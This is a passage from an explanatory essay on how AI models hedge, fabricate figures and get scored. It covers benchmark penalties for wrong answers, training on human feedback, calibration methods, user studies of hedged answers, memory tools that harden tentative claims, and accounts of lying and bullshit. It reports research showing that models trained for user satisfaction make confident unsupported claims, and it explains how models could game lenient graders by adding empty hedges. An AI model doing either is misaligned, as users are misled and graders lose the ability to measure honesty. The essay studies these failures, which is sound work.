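| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to guess, not from having less knowledge.

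Such incentives don't fully determine what companies do, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it left most of these questions unanswered. But the incentives can make an improvement look like a setback. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%.

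### Making wrong answers cost something

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

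This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4*p* − 3. A model that is exactly 75% sure can expect to gain 0.75 points from being right and lose 0.75 from being wrong, so it might as well abstain. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

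For the survey case, suppose the model has the five-person base rate and the grader accepts any range that includes the true share:

| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40%" | 2% | 0.02 | −2.9 |
| "Between 30 and 50%" | 40% | 0.40 | −1.4 |
| "Between 20 and 65%" | 78% | 0.78 | 0.1 |
| "I don't know" | n/a | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes inventing a figure a very bad choice but still allows a vague but defensible estimate. Because it doesn't reward precision, "between 0 and 100%" would get full marks, so the tester also has to specify how narrow a range must be.

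Models abstain more when a penalty is announced, but not enough. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with a penalty of 3, all four had negative average scores on SimpleQA, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### When a hedge costs nothing

A hedged answer is a third option besides a plain answer and an abstention, and its effect depends on how the grader scores it. Suppose a grader gives "possibly 40%" full credit when the figure is right and zero when it is wrong. The hedged answer's expected score is then *p*, while the plain answer's is still 4*p* − 3, so the hedged answer scores higher whenever *p* is below 1. A model trained against this grader would learn to put "possibly" in front of every answer, whether the question was about the capital of France or a survey it had never heard of, and the word would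 carry no information.

Most graders ignore hedges. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, has a language model sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The model's instructions allow hedging and guessing as long as the response includes the right answer and nothing false. A wrong answer is marked incorrect even if it begins with "it is possible that" or "although i'm not sure, i think". So "40% agreed", "it appears that 40% agreed" and "my guess is 40%" would all get the same mark.

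*SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that search the web, reuses these rules, and so do Tao and colleagues. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to ignore "linguistic cues" and to count even random guesses as attempts. Ignoring the wording is sensible when researchers measure it separately, as Tao and colleagues did. But where a leaderboard reports only correctness, an honest hedge scores no better than a misleading one. Kalai and colleagues, who used SimpleQA's standard grader in February 2026, say tests still need adapting to handle phrases like "I would guess".

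Approximators are an exception. In one of SimpleQA's examples, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. If the organisers had counted 46%, then "40% agreed" would be wrong, while "approximately 40% agreed" would presumably count as not attempted. If they had counted exactly 40%, the instructions seem to make the approximate answer correct. The grader is again forgiving, so a model penalised for errors should put "approximately" before every number. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, gives its grader an accepted range for each numerical answer, which at least settles how close an answer must be. It also counts an answer that lists several candidates as not attempted unless the answer commits to one.

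For a hedge to carry information, it must be worth less than a plain answer when the answer is right and cost less when it is wrong. These scores would work:

| Reply | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40%" | 1 | −3 | Above 83% |
| "Possibly 40%" | 0.5 | −0.5 | Between 50 and 83% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | Below 50% |

A reader who knew that a model was trained with these scores could infer its confidence from the word "possibly". The scores also rank outcomes in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec.

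### Scoring a stated probability

A proper scoring rule does the same for every level of confidence. Under such a rule, a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting her true probability. The Brier score is a common example. If the model says that its answer has a probability *q* of being right, it loses (1 − *q*)² points when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. If the true probability is *p*, the expected loss is:

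*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Once the model has chosen its answer, it can change only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. With the five-person base rate, the answer "between 30 and 50%" has a 40% chance of being right. The model's expected loss is 0.24 points if it gives its confidence as 40%, 0.40 if it gives 0%, and 0.49 if it gives 90%.

A test can't rely on the Brier score alone, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating a zero probability that it is right. The test also has to reward right answers. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination.

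A proper scoring rule also doesn't depend on where a probability came from. A model with the five-person base rate would get an excellent expected score for answering "It appears that 40% agreed, with a probability of 2%", even though "it appears" implies evidence that the model doesn't have.

### Training on people's approval

If graders ignore hedges, something else must shape how models hedge, and training on human feedback is a likely candidate. In this training, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers the second scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier research, notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the scoring model learns this preference.

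Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what such training does to truthfulness. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth, and their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it "believes". For each statement, *p* is the probability that the model gives to its being true, taken from a multiple-choice question, and *y* is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is:

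BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average values of *p* for statements that the model claims are true and false, *σ* is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is now the share of statements that it claims are true. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it claims that only the first two are true, *r* is about 0.95 and the index is about 0.05. If it claims that only the first and last are true, the two averages are equal and the index is 1. A model that systematically claims the opposite of what it believes would also have a low index, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, but *r* would be negative.

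Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The models played shopping assistants, and the index rose from 0.38 to 0.67. A further experiment on this task comes close to the survey case. The user wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product sometimes left it out. This is what Llama 3 8B then claimed:

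| Claim about the unspecified feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The assistant doesn't know | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

The model could report when information was missing before this training, but mostly stopped doing so afterwards. Liang and colleagues think it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Commercial developers train for more than users' immediate satisfaction, so the size of the change probably doesn't carry over to their models.

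Liang and colleagues also counted weasel words, such as "many experts say" and "it could be argued". Training increased these by 26.8% in the shopping answers and by about 10% in answers to two other sets of questions. In the shopping answers, it increased unsupported claims stated plainly even more, by 55.6%.

Weasel words were the most common form of bullshit in answers about politics. On questions of political opinion, they appeared in 36% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% from GPT-4o mini. Some of these hedges may have been reasonable, since "it could be argued" is often true of a political question. The labels are also questionable. A language model assigned them, and although it matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

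The index would miss some fabrications. If a model assigns a high probability to "40% agreed" and states it as true, the claim matches the model's belief and helps keep the index low, even if the model was never given any information about the survey.

### Training hedges to match confidence

Developers can also train a model directly on well-chosen hedges. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It works in three steps:

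1. Ask the model the same question ten times and measure its confidence in each answer by repeated sampling, as the faithfulness score does.
2. Add a phrase that people associate with that level of confidence. From 0.4 to 0.55 it is "possible", from 0.55 to 0.7 "likely", and above 0.9 "certain".
3. Train the model on the hedged answers, so that it learns to produce them without the repeated sampling.

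The experiment used three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 5,654 trivia questions. The models started with faithfulness scores of 0.52 or 0.53, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. Telling them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79 when another model had worked the hedges into the sentences, and raised them less when a phrase like "It is likely" followed the answer. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

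Eikema and colleagues asked OLMo 2 13B who directed *Two of Us*. When told to express uncertainty, the original model named John Henderson "according to IMdb" and added that it couldn't be certain. The trained model answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. This answer cited no source and made its doubt plain, but it still didn't indicate whether the model had any reason to mention Elsley.

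In the survey case, a model that answered "40% agreed" in four of ten attempts would learn to write "it is somewhat doubtful that 40% agreed". If it gave that answer all ten times, it would learn to write "it is certain that 40% agreed", and so state its fabrication more firmly. The method teaches models to report low confidence, but it reveals missing evidence only when the lack of evidence makes their answers vary.

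Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, add a second kind of self-assessment. Their model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and training rewards scores that match how much its sampled answers agree. Training also rewards correct answers, as well as scores that match how often the model is right. Earlier researchers had used the Brier score for that last goal.

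The new part is that the model must also predict how well its confidence scores will match. If *F* is the share of sentences whose scores really do match, and *F̂* is the model's prediction, the accuracy of its self-judgement is:

*Z* = 1 − (*F̂* − *F*)²

When a response has better-than-average confidence scores, training multiplies the part of its reward signal that comes from those scores by 1 + *Z*, where *Z* measures how accurately the model predicted the share of its scores that would match. If the model predicts 80% and only 50% match, *Z* is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. A perfect prediction would double the signal. The model therefore learns most from responses in which it reported its confidence well and correctly judged that it had done so.

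Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. After training on a single dataset, the method worked across ten tasks without reducing accuracy. A separate language model then turns the scores into hedges suited to the reader and the task. People who compared the hedges on how natural, varied, helpful and suitable they were preferred them to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average.

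But a model that always invents the same figure will again look confident, and training it to predict its own consistency accurately will reinforce that confidence. The rewriting step adds another risk because it chooses hedges from a confidence score, which doesn't show whether the model had a source. If "it appears" were an option for a score of 0.7, the step could choose it even when the model had no source. Like Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, this method teaches a model to report low confidence but not missing evidence.

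### Paying a model to abstain

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt. They asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so answering beats "I don't know" only if *p* is above 0.7. The prompt also included five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

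A model can reduce its errors simply by refusing more often, so after each refusal Zong and colleagues made it give its best guess anyway. This showed whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers. These are GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
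| No special instructions | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

Just permitting models to say "I don't know" made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its correct answers and Llama 3 8B refuse nearly everything. I-CALM avoided this, and further tests suggested that the announced payoffs accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-5 mini was still overconfident with I-CALM. Answering only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right should have kept the share of wrong answers below 30%, but the share was higher. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number did slightly better than I-CALM, with 32% wrong, although I-CALM did better on average across three models.

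I-CALM comes closest to asking for evidence, because one of its principles mentions it. But every question in the experiment had a known answer, and Zong and colleagues measured only whether models withheld answers that were likely to be wrong. They set aside questions that the available information can't answer. In the survey case, a prompt like this might well produce "I don't know", which would be much better than an invented figure, but the user wouldn't know whether the model had no data or had conflicting reports. A model that was wrongly sure of 40% would still give that figure.

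Teaching a model to report missing evidence requires a reward based on what information it had, not on how sure it was. Liang and colleagues' shopping task could provide such a reward because the researchers chose which product details the assistant received. A trainer could penalise every claim about an unspecified feature, even if the claim was confident or happened to be correct, and reward the assistant for reporting that the information was missing. This is much harder for facts that a model may have learned in training, because the trainer would first have to find out whether they were in the data.

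## What readers conclude from a hedge

Even a model whose hedges matched its evidence perfectly could mislead people, because readers don't all interpret a hedge the same way.

### What "likely" means to different people

According to the research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people interpret a probability word fairly consistently but differ a lot from one another. One reader may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Some studies suggest that even the same person may read a word differently in a different context.

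The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to avoid this problem by defining the terms in its reports. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. According to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, the answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that some readers put the terms in the wrong order.

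Definitions only help people who see them, and when Budescu and colleagues provided a link to the IPCC's definitions, participants clicked on it about one time in eight. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested several alternatives on 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought a phrase could mean, and the researchers compared this range with the official one. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

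The average overlap was 32% when participants saw no definitions and 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. A link to the definitions or a pop-up over the phrase helped much less. So a model with a good base rate should probably write "probably less than half agreed (about a two in three chance)" instead of leaving the reader to interpret "probably".

These studies measured how probable a claim sounds to readers. They didn't ask whether a hedge makes readers think that the writer has evidence.

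### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For some of them, half of the answers started with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Others saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

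| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers, no hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 75% | 73% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 78% | 68% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect compared with no hedges, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they work better than impersonal ones. That conclusion is less certain because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the drop was larger with the impersonal hedge (from 85% to 71%) than with the first-person one (from 80% to 73%).

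The hedges helped most when the AI was wrong, but participants who read a hedged wrong answer still repeated it about half of the time. People without the AI got the same questions wrong only about a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system hedged. Most thought it had trouble with the question, for instance because it found no answer or found conflicting ones. A few suspected that it wanted to seem thoughtful or avoid responsibility. Among those who saw impersonal hedges, 52% blamed a hard question or conflicting or unreliable information, and 7% blamed the system's own limits. With first-person hedges, the figures were 41% and 21%.

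This matters for the survey case because "it appears" is impersonal, so the user may well conclude that the published results are unclear when the model has never seen any. Participants in the experiment had more reason to think of sources because the answers came with links, but "it appears" also suggests a source.

Small changes in the wording of a hedge can greatly change how often readers rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question when it began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% for "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may not mean much. But people clearly relied much less on an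 uncertain guess than on a mildly confident answer.

### Longer and more detailed answers

Other features of an answer can counteract its hedges. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60, and they generally overestimated how often the models were right.

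Steyvers and colleagues then had the models include "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" in explanations of different lengths. People adjusted their confidence to match these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model follows "it appears that approximately 40% agreed" with a paragraph about car ownership and older residents, the user will probably trust the figure more, even though the model has no information about the survey.

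When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right became much more accurate. Participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Similarly, a hedge might make the user in the survey case doubt the 40%, but she still wouldn't know the real share.

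Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both the detail and the confidence of AI answers. Their 304 participants rated how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also shifted beliefs, but persuaded fewer people to change sides. Wu and colleagues counted statistics as detail, along with citations and separate facts, so an invented percentage would make an answer more detailed. A moderately confident tone may then make that answer more persuasive than a very confident one would.

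A misplaced hedge can do harm as well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested a system that hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high. Of the 42 contributions it hedged, 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Hedging made people accept the 13 correct contributions less often, 49% of the time instead of 87%. People accepted the errors it failed to hedge slightly more often, 62% of the time instead of 56%. That rise may be due to chance, or people may have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

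### Vague answers and signs of a source

Developers could also remove doubtful claims or make them vaguer. Do and Geyer (2025) tested both in *Hide or Highlight*, with 148 employees of their company. The participants read AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

| What happened to the wrong facts | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Right judgements |
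|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3.22 | 78% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Removed, leaving "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

An example of the last method is changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Do and Geyer knew from human checks which facts were wrong, and they edited the vague versions so that nothing false remained. "Approximately 40%" is still quite specific and nobody has checked it, so it isn't the same sort of improvement. A comparable change would be "some respondents agreed", which is almost certainly true but gives the user very little information.

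The vague version may also have hidden the problem. Participants who read it gave the lowest ratings for understanding when the AI might be wrong, 2.97 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for those who saw highlights, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on these questions. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was right or wrong. The questions covered snake plant care, a physics problem and the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with source icons, and some with source icons and a sentence that sounded sure or unsure.

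These confidence indicators had small effects. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5, and low-confidence ones 3.62. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, while the answer's correctness made a very large one. Wrong answers presented with high confidence reduced trust in the chatbot the most.

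The indicators' effects vanished in the end because the researchers told everyone the truth, so the result doesn't show that indicators hardly matter. A user who asks about a small local survey may be left with her first impression because she never sees the official count, or sees it only after she has used the figure.

The sentences expressing uncertainty in this experiment were claims about evidence, such as "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". People who saw sentences like this with source icons gave the highest average rating, 3.50 out of 5, for whether the chatbot gave them enough information to judge its accuracy. They saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open any of the sources.

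Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, while another thought it meant that the answer was faithful to its source. So even a label meant only to express probability can make some people think that the system has checked a source.

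Kim, Steyvers, Warren and their colleagues all varied how sure an AI sounded, but none tested an answer like "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%". In a simple experiment, participants could read the same figure with "it appears", "my guess is" or an admission that the model has no data, then say where they think the number came from and whether they would put it in a report.

### Whether a number sticks anyway

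An honest warning might not be enough if the number still influences the reader, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (Bornmann and Ganser, 2025) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, even though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

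A 55-point difference between the starting numbers produced a 20-point difference between the estimates. If an AI's guess had the same effect, a user who read 60% instead of 40% would give an estimate about 7 points higher, even if she knew the model had picked the figure at random. This would be separate from the effect of "around", which changes beliefs because the reader assumes the speaker had a reason to choose that number.

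The effect can be much weaker. Bornmann and Ganser asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers they had cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some first had to say whether a paper's quality was higher or lower than their questionnaire access code, a random number. The code had a small but statistically significant effect on the ratings. In an earlier survey, where researchers only had to type in the code, it had no detectable effect.

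People may need to compare a number with their own estimate before it influences them, but Grau and Bohner (2014) found in *Anchoring Revisited* that even this isn't always enough. In two studies with 184 participants, the usual anchoring effect appeared when people gave an unexpected answer to the comparison, such as "higher than the high number". It weakened or reversed when they gave the expected answer.

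A user who reads "my guess is 40%" may well wonder whether the true share is higher or lower, even though nobody formally asks her to compare them. Unlike an access code, the number also answers her question. Irrelevant numbers can affect medical judgements too. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, participants who spun an 8 on a wheel rated a hypothetical patient's pain higher than participants who spun a 2 did.

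Bornmann and Ganser cite earlier research in which anchoring persisted even when people knew about it and tried to correct for it. If the model bases its guess on a useful base rate, the guess is informative and can reasonably have some influence on the user. Without a useful base rate, the number should have no influence, but it may still have some even if the model says "this is arbitrary." This is another reason to leave the number out unless the user needs one.

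### How a hedge gets lost

Suppose the user writes a report. She can't copy "My guess is 40%" into it, because the guess would read as her own. She has to rewrite it, perhaps as "an AI model guessed 40%", and may then realise that the figure isn't worth including. But she can paste in "It appears that approximately 40% agreed" unchanged, and her readers will think that she has evidence. If she puts the result in a table, there may be room only for "40%", without the hedge.

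She might check the figure first, but many people wouldn't. Warren and colleagues also asked 1,000 American AI users why they double-check AI answers. Only 52% said they did it to make sure information was accurate before sharing it.

Software can lose hedges too. Some AI assistants use memory products that pick out facts from a conversation and store them for later. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two of these, mem0 and LangMem, with remarks about an employee called Alice. In one case, mem0 changed "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" to "Alice's clearance is admin". Both products turned the tentative remark into a confident statement in every test of this kind, while a simpler system that stored the original words never did.

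Kwon then gave such statements to AI agents that decided whether to grant Alice's requests for access to a computer system. Alice was really a "viewer", with much more limited rights.

| What the agent read | Requests wrongly granted, across five models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0 to 40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0 to 40% |
| A note that her role was recorded but never verified | 0 to 1% |

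The exact percentages depend on the requests that Kwon wrote, but the agents were clearly much more cautious when the hedge was still there. Most of the models, however, treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. If "it appears" works the same way, the survey answer could mislead an agent even if the memory preserved every word. The note about verification is the closest thing in these experiments to an admission that no evidence exists, and it worked best, although the readers were models, not people.

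Adding a warning label afterwards was less effective than keeping the original wording. When Kwon marked the rewritten memories "unverified", the agents still wrongly granted 20 to 54% of requests. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory made them refer every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Giving the agents a staff directory to check solved the problem in all three models tested, but only because the directory was accurate.

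The same process could turn an invented survey result into apparent evidence. The model writes "it appears that approximately 40% agreed", and the memory stores "40% of respondents agreed", with a date. A week later, the user asks for a letter to the council. The model finds the stored result, so "it appears" would seem justified, although the only source is the model's own fabrication.

### Who is responsible for a missing hedge

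On Van Elswyk's view, a user who repeats a model's figure without "my guess is" would have to defend it herself. That seems fair if the answer included a clear warning that the model had no data, because she hid that warning from her readers.

One way to tell whether the model is also at fault is to put its hedge back into the user's report. If the restored wording were "an AI model with no data on this survey guessed 40%", readers would know the number was a guess, so the fault would lie in leaving those words out. If it were "it appears that approximately 40% agreed", readers would still think that somebody had seen a result. In that case, the user made the claim stronger by dropping the hedge, but the model's answer had already misrepresented the basis for the number.

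A clear hedge isn't always enough, because a speaker can sometimes predict that it will be separated from the answer. If a user asks for a table of survey results with one number in each cell, a warning above the table may not be copied with it. Writing "No data" in the cell is safer than writing 40% with a caveat elsewhere. A model can't be expected to foresee every careless reader, but here the user has told it how she will use the answer.

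Responsibility is easier to assign when the same company runs the assistant and its memory. The company can't blame a careless reader for dropping the hedge, because its own software removed it. It could store the original wording and record that the figure came from the model, not from the survey's organisers.

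## How existing standards judge a qualified statement without a basis

People made up figures and hedged them long before language models did, so several professions already have standards that apply to the survey answer. Those standards lead to different judgments of it, mainly because some depend on what the speaker believed and others on what evidence the speaker had.

### Whether a hedged statement can be a lie

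On the usual definition, a person lies if she asserts something she believes to be false. Marsili argues in *Lying and Certainty* that this is too narrow. Suppose a political leader announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction while thinking it probably doesn't. He isn't certain that his statement is false, but he still seems to be lying. Marsili therefore requires only that the speaker be more confident that the statement is false than true.

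This works well for yes-or-no questions but gives surprising results for exact figures. With the earlier five-person base rate, "40% agreed" has a 2% chance of being right, so anyone who weighed that evidence and still asserted the figure would count as lying. So would anyone who said "approximately 40% agreed", if that means within 10 points, because it has only a 40% chance of being right. Most people would probably hesitate to call someone a liar for stating her best estimate too confidently.

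On Marsili's account, a hedge lowers both the confidence a speaker expresses and her commitment to the claim. If the commitment falls far enough, she is no longer asserting anything. "Perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant" isn't a promise, and "perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" is only a supposition. Someone who offers that supposition while sure that Plato won't quit has misled her listener without lying. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili groups guesses with suppositions.

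A speaker who says "probably" still seems to commit to the claim enough to be capable of lying. If the political leader is sure that Iraq has no such weapons, he can lie by saying that it probably has them. "It appears" is harder to classify, but since it implies that the speaker has evidence, it sounds closer to "probably" than to "perhaps".

*Gradual Lies* (2026) proposes that lying comes in degrees, measured by subtracting the speaker's degree of belief from the strength of the assertion. With the earlier illustrative values of 1.0 for the plain answer and 0.7 for "it appears", a model that gave its answer of 40% a 2% chance of being right would score 0.98 without the hedge and 0.68 with it, so the hedge reduces the lie by less than a third. But if the model always answers 40% and we treat that consistency as belief, both answers score zero or less, even though the model still has no data.

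Experiments suggest that people rarely accept a disclaimer as an excuse. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, Arico and Fallis gave 216 students short stories in which somebody makes a false statement. In one, Jamie has broken Chris's trophy and blames Mel, then adds that she was "kinda drunk" and could be wrong. On a scale from 1 ("definitely did not lie") to 7 ("definitely lied"), the students rated false statements with disclaimers like this 6.34 on average, compared with about 6.9 for ordinary lies.

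But Jamie knew the truth, and the model in the survey case doesn't. Arico and Fallis also asked only about the plain claim before the disclaimer, so a hedge inside the claim might have a different effect. They admit their results would look the same if students called every false statement a lie, although other researchers have found that adults don't call honest mistakes lies. A closer test would be a story in which Jamie slept through the party and named Mel at random.

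Even a perfect account of lying might not count the survey answer as a lie, because these accounts compare a speaker's words with her beliefs. Marsili says that the strength of the speaker's grounds doesn't matter. The exception is a hedge that makes a claim about evidence. If "it appears that 40% agreed" means that there is evidence for the figure, a speaker who knows she has none is lying about the evidence, even if she has no opinion about the figure. Showing that a model lied in this way would require showing that it had registered its own lack of data, and researchers have so far found only partial signs of such a state.

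### Bullshit

Marsili thinks that a speaker who has no opinion about what she says is usually bullshitting, not lying. Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a philosophical term in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

One of Frankfurt's examples involves no attempt to deceive anyone. Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, was in hospital after having her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt thinks her carelessness bothered him. Pascal did feel terrible, but she described her condition in terms she had no basis for and hadn't tried to get right.

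According to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, people often judge bullshitters less harshly than liars, and Frankfurt suspected that this tolerance does more long-term harm to public knowledge than lying does.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They distinguish soft bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is designed to produce text that looks human rather than text that is true. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, if we are willing to attribute intentions to it.

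An obvious objection is that only an agent with motives can be indifferent to truth. A broken thermometer gives wrong readings, but nobody would accuse it of not caring about the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, not an intention, and a system that can't care about anything certainly lacks that concern. On this answer the label still applies, but it is no longer much of a criticism, because a thermometer also lacks concern for truth, even when its reading is right.

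Calling everything a model writes bullshit creates a practical problem, because the label then applies equally to an invented percentage and to one the model copied correctly from the organisers' report. It also hides differences between models, such as those Liang and colleagues measured when they trained shopping assistants to please their users.

A definition that applies to individual statements would be more useful, and Fallis sketches one in a footnote to *What is Lying*. He suggests that you are bullshitting if you say something for which you lack adequate evidence, or believe you lack it, when you believe Grice's rule about evidence is in effect. If we drop the references to belief, the definition covers statements made without adequate evidence where people expect such evidence, and we can apply it without finding out what a model cares about.

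This sense of "bullshit" fits the survey case better than lying does. The user expects the result of a count, but the model has seen no data from the survey. Hedging would help only if the hedged claim needed no more evidence than the model has, and "it appears" still requires some. If the model has some reason for its guess, "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%" isn't bullshit in this sense, because the model is telling the user not to expect evidence about the survey itself.

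### Fraud and the basis a speaker implies

American law has a rule about speakers who imply a basis they don't have. It appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law on civil wrongs that judges often follow, although it doesn't bind them. Under section 526, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if any of these is true of the speaker:

- He knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it.
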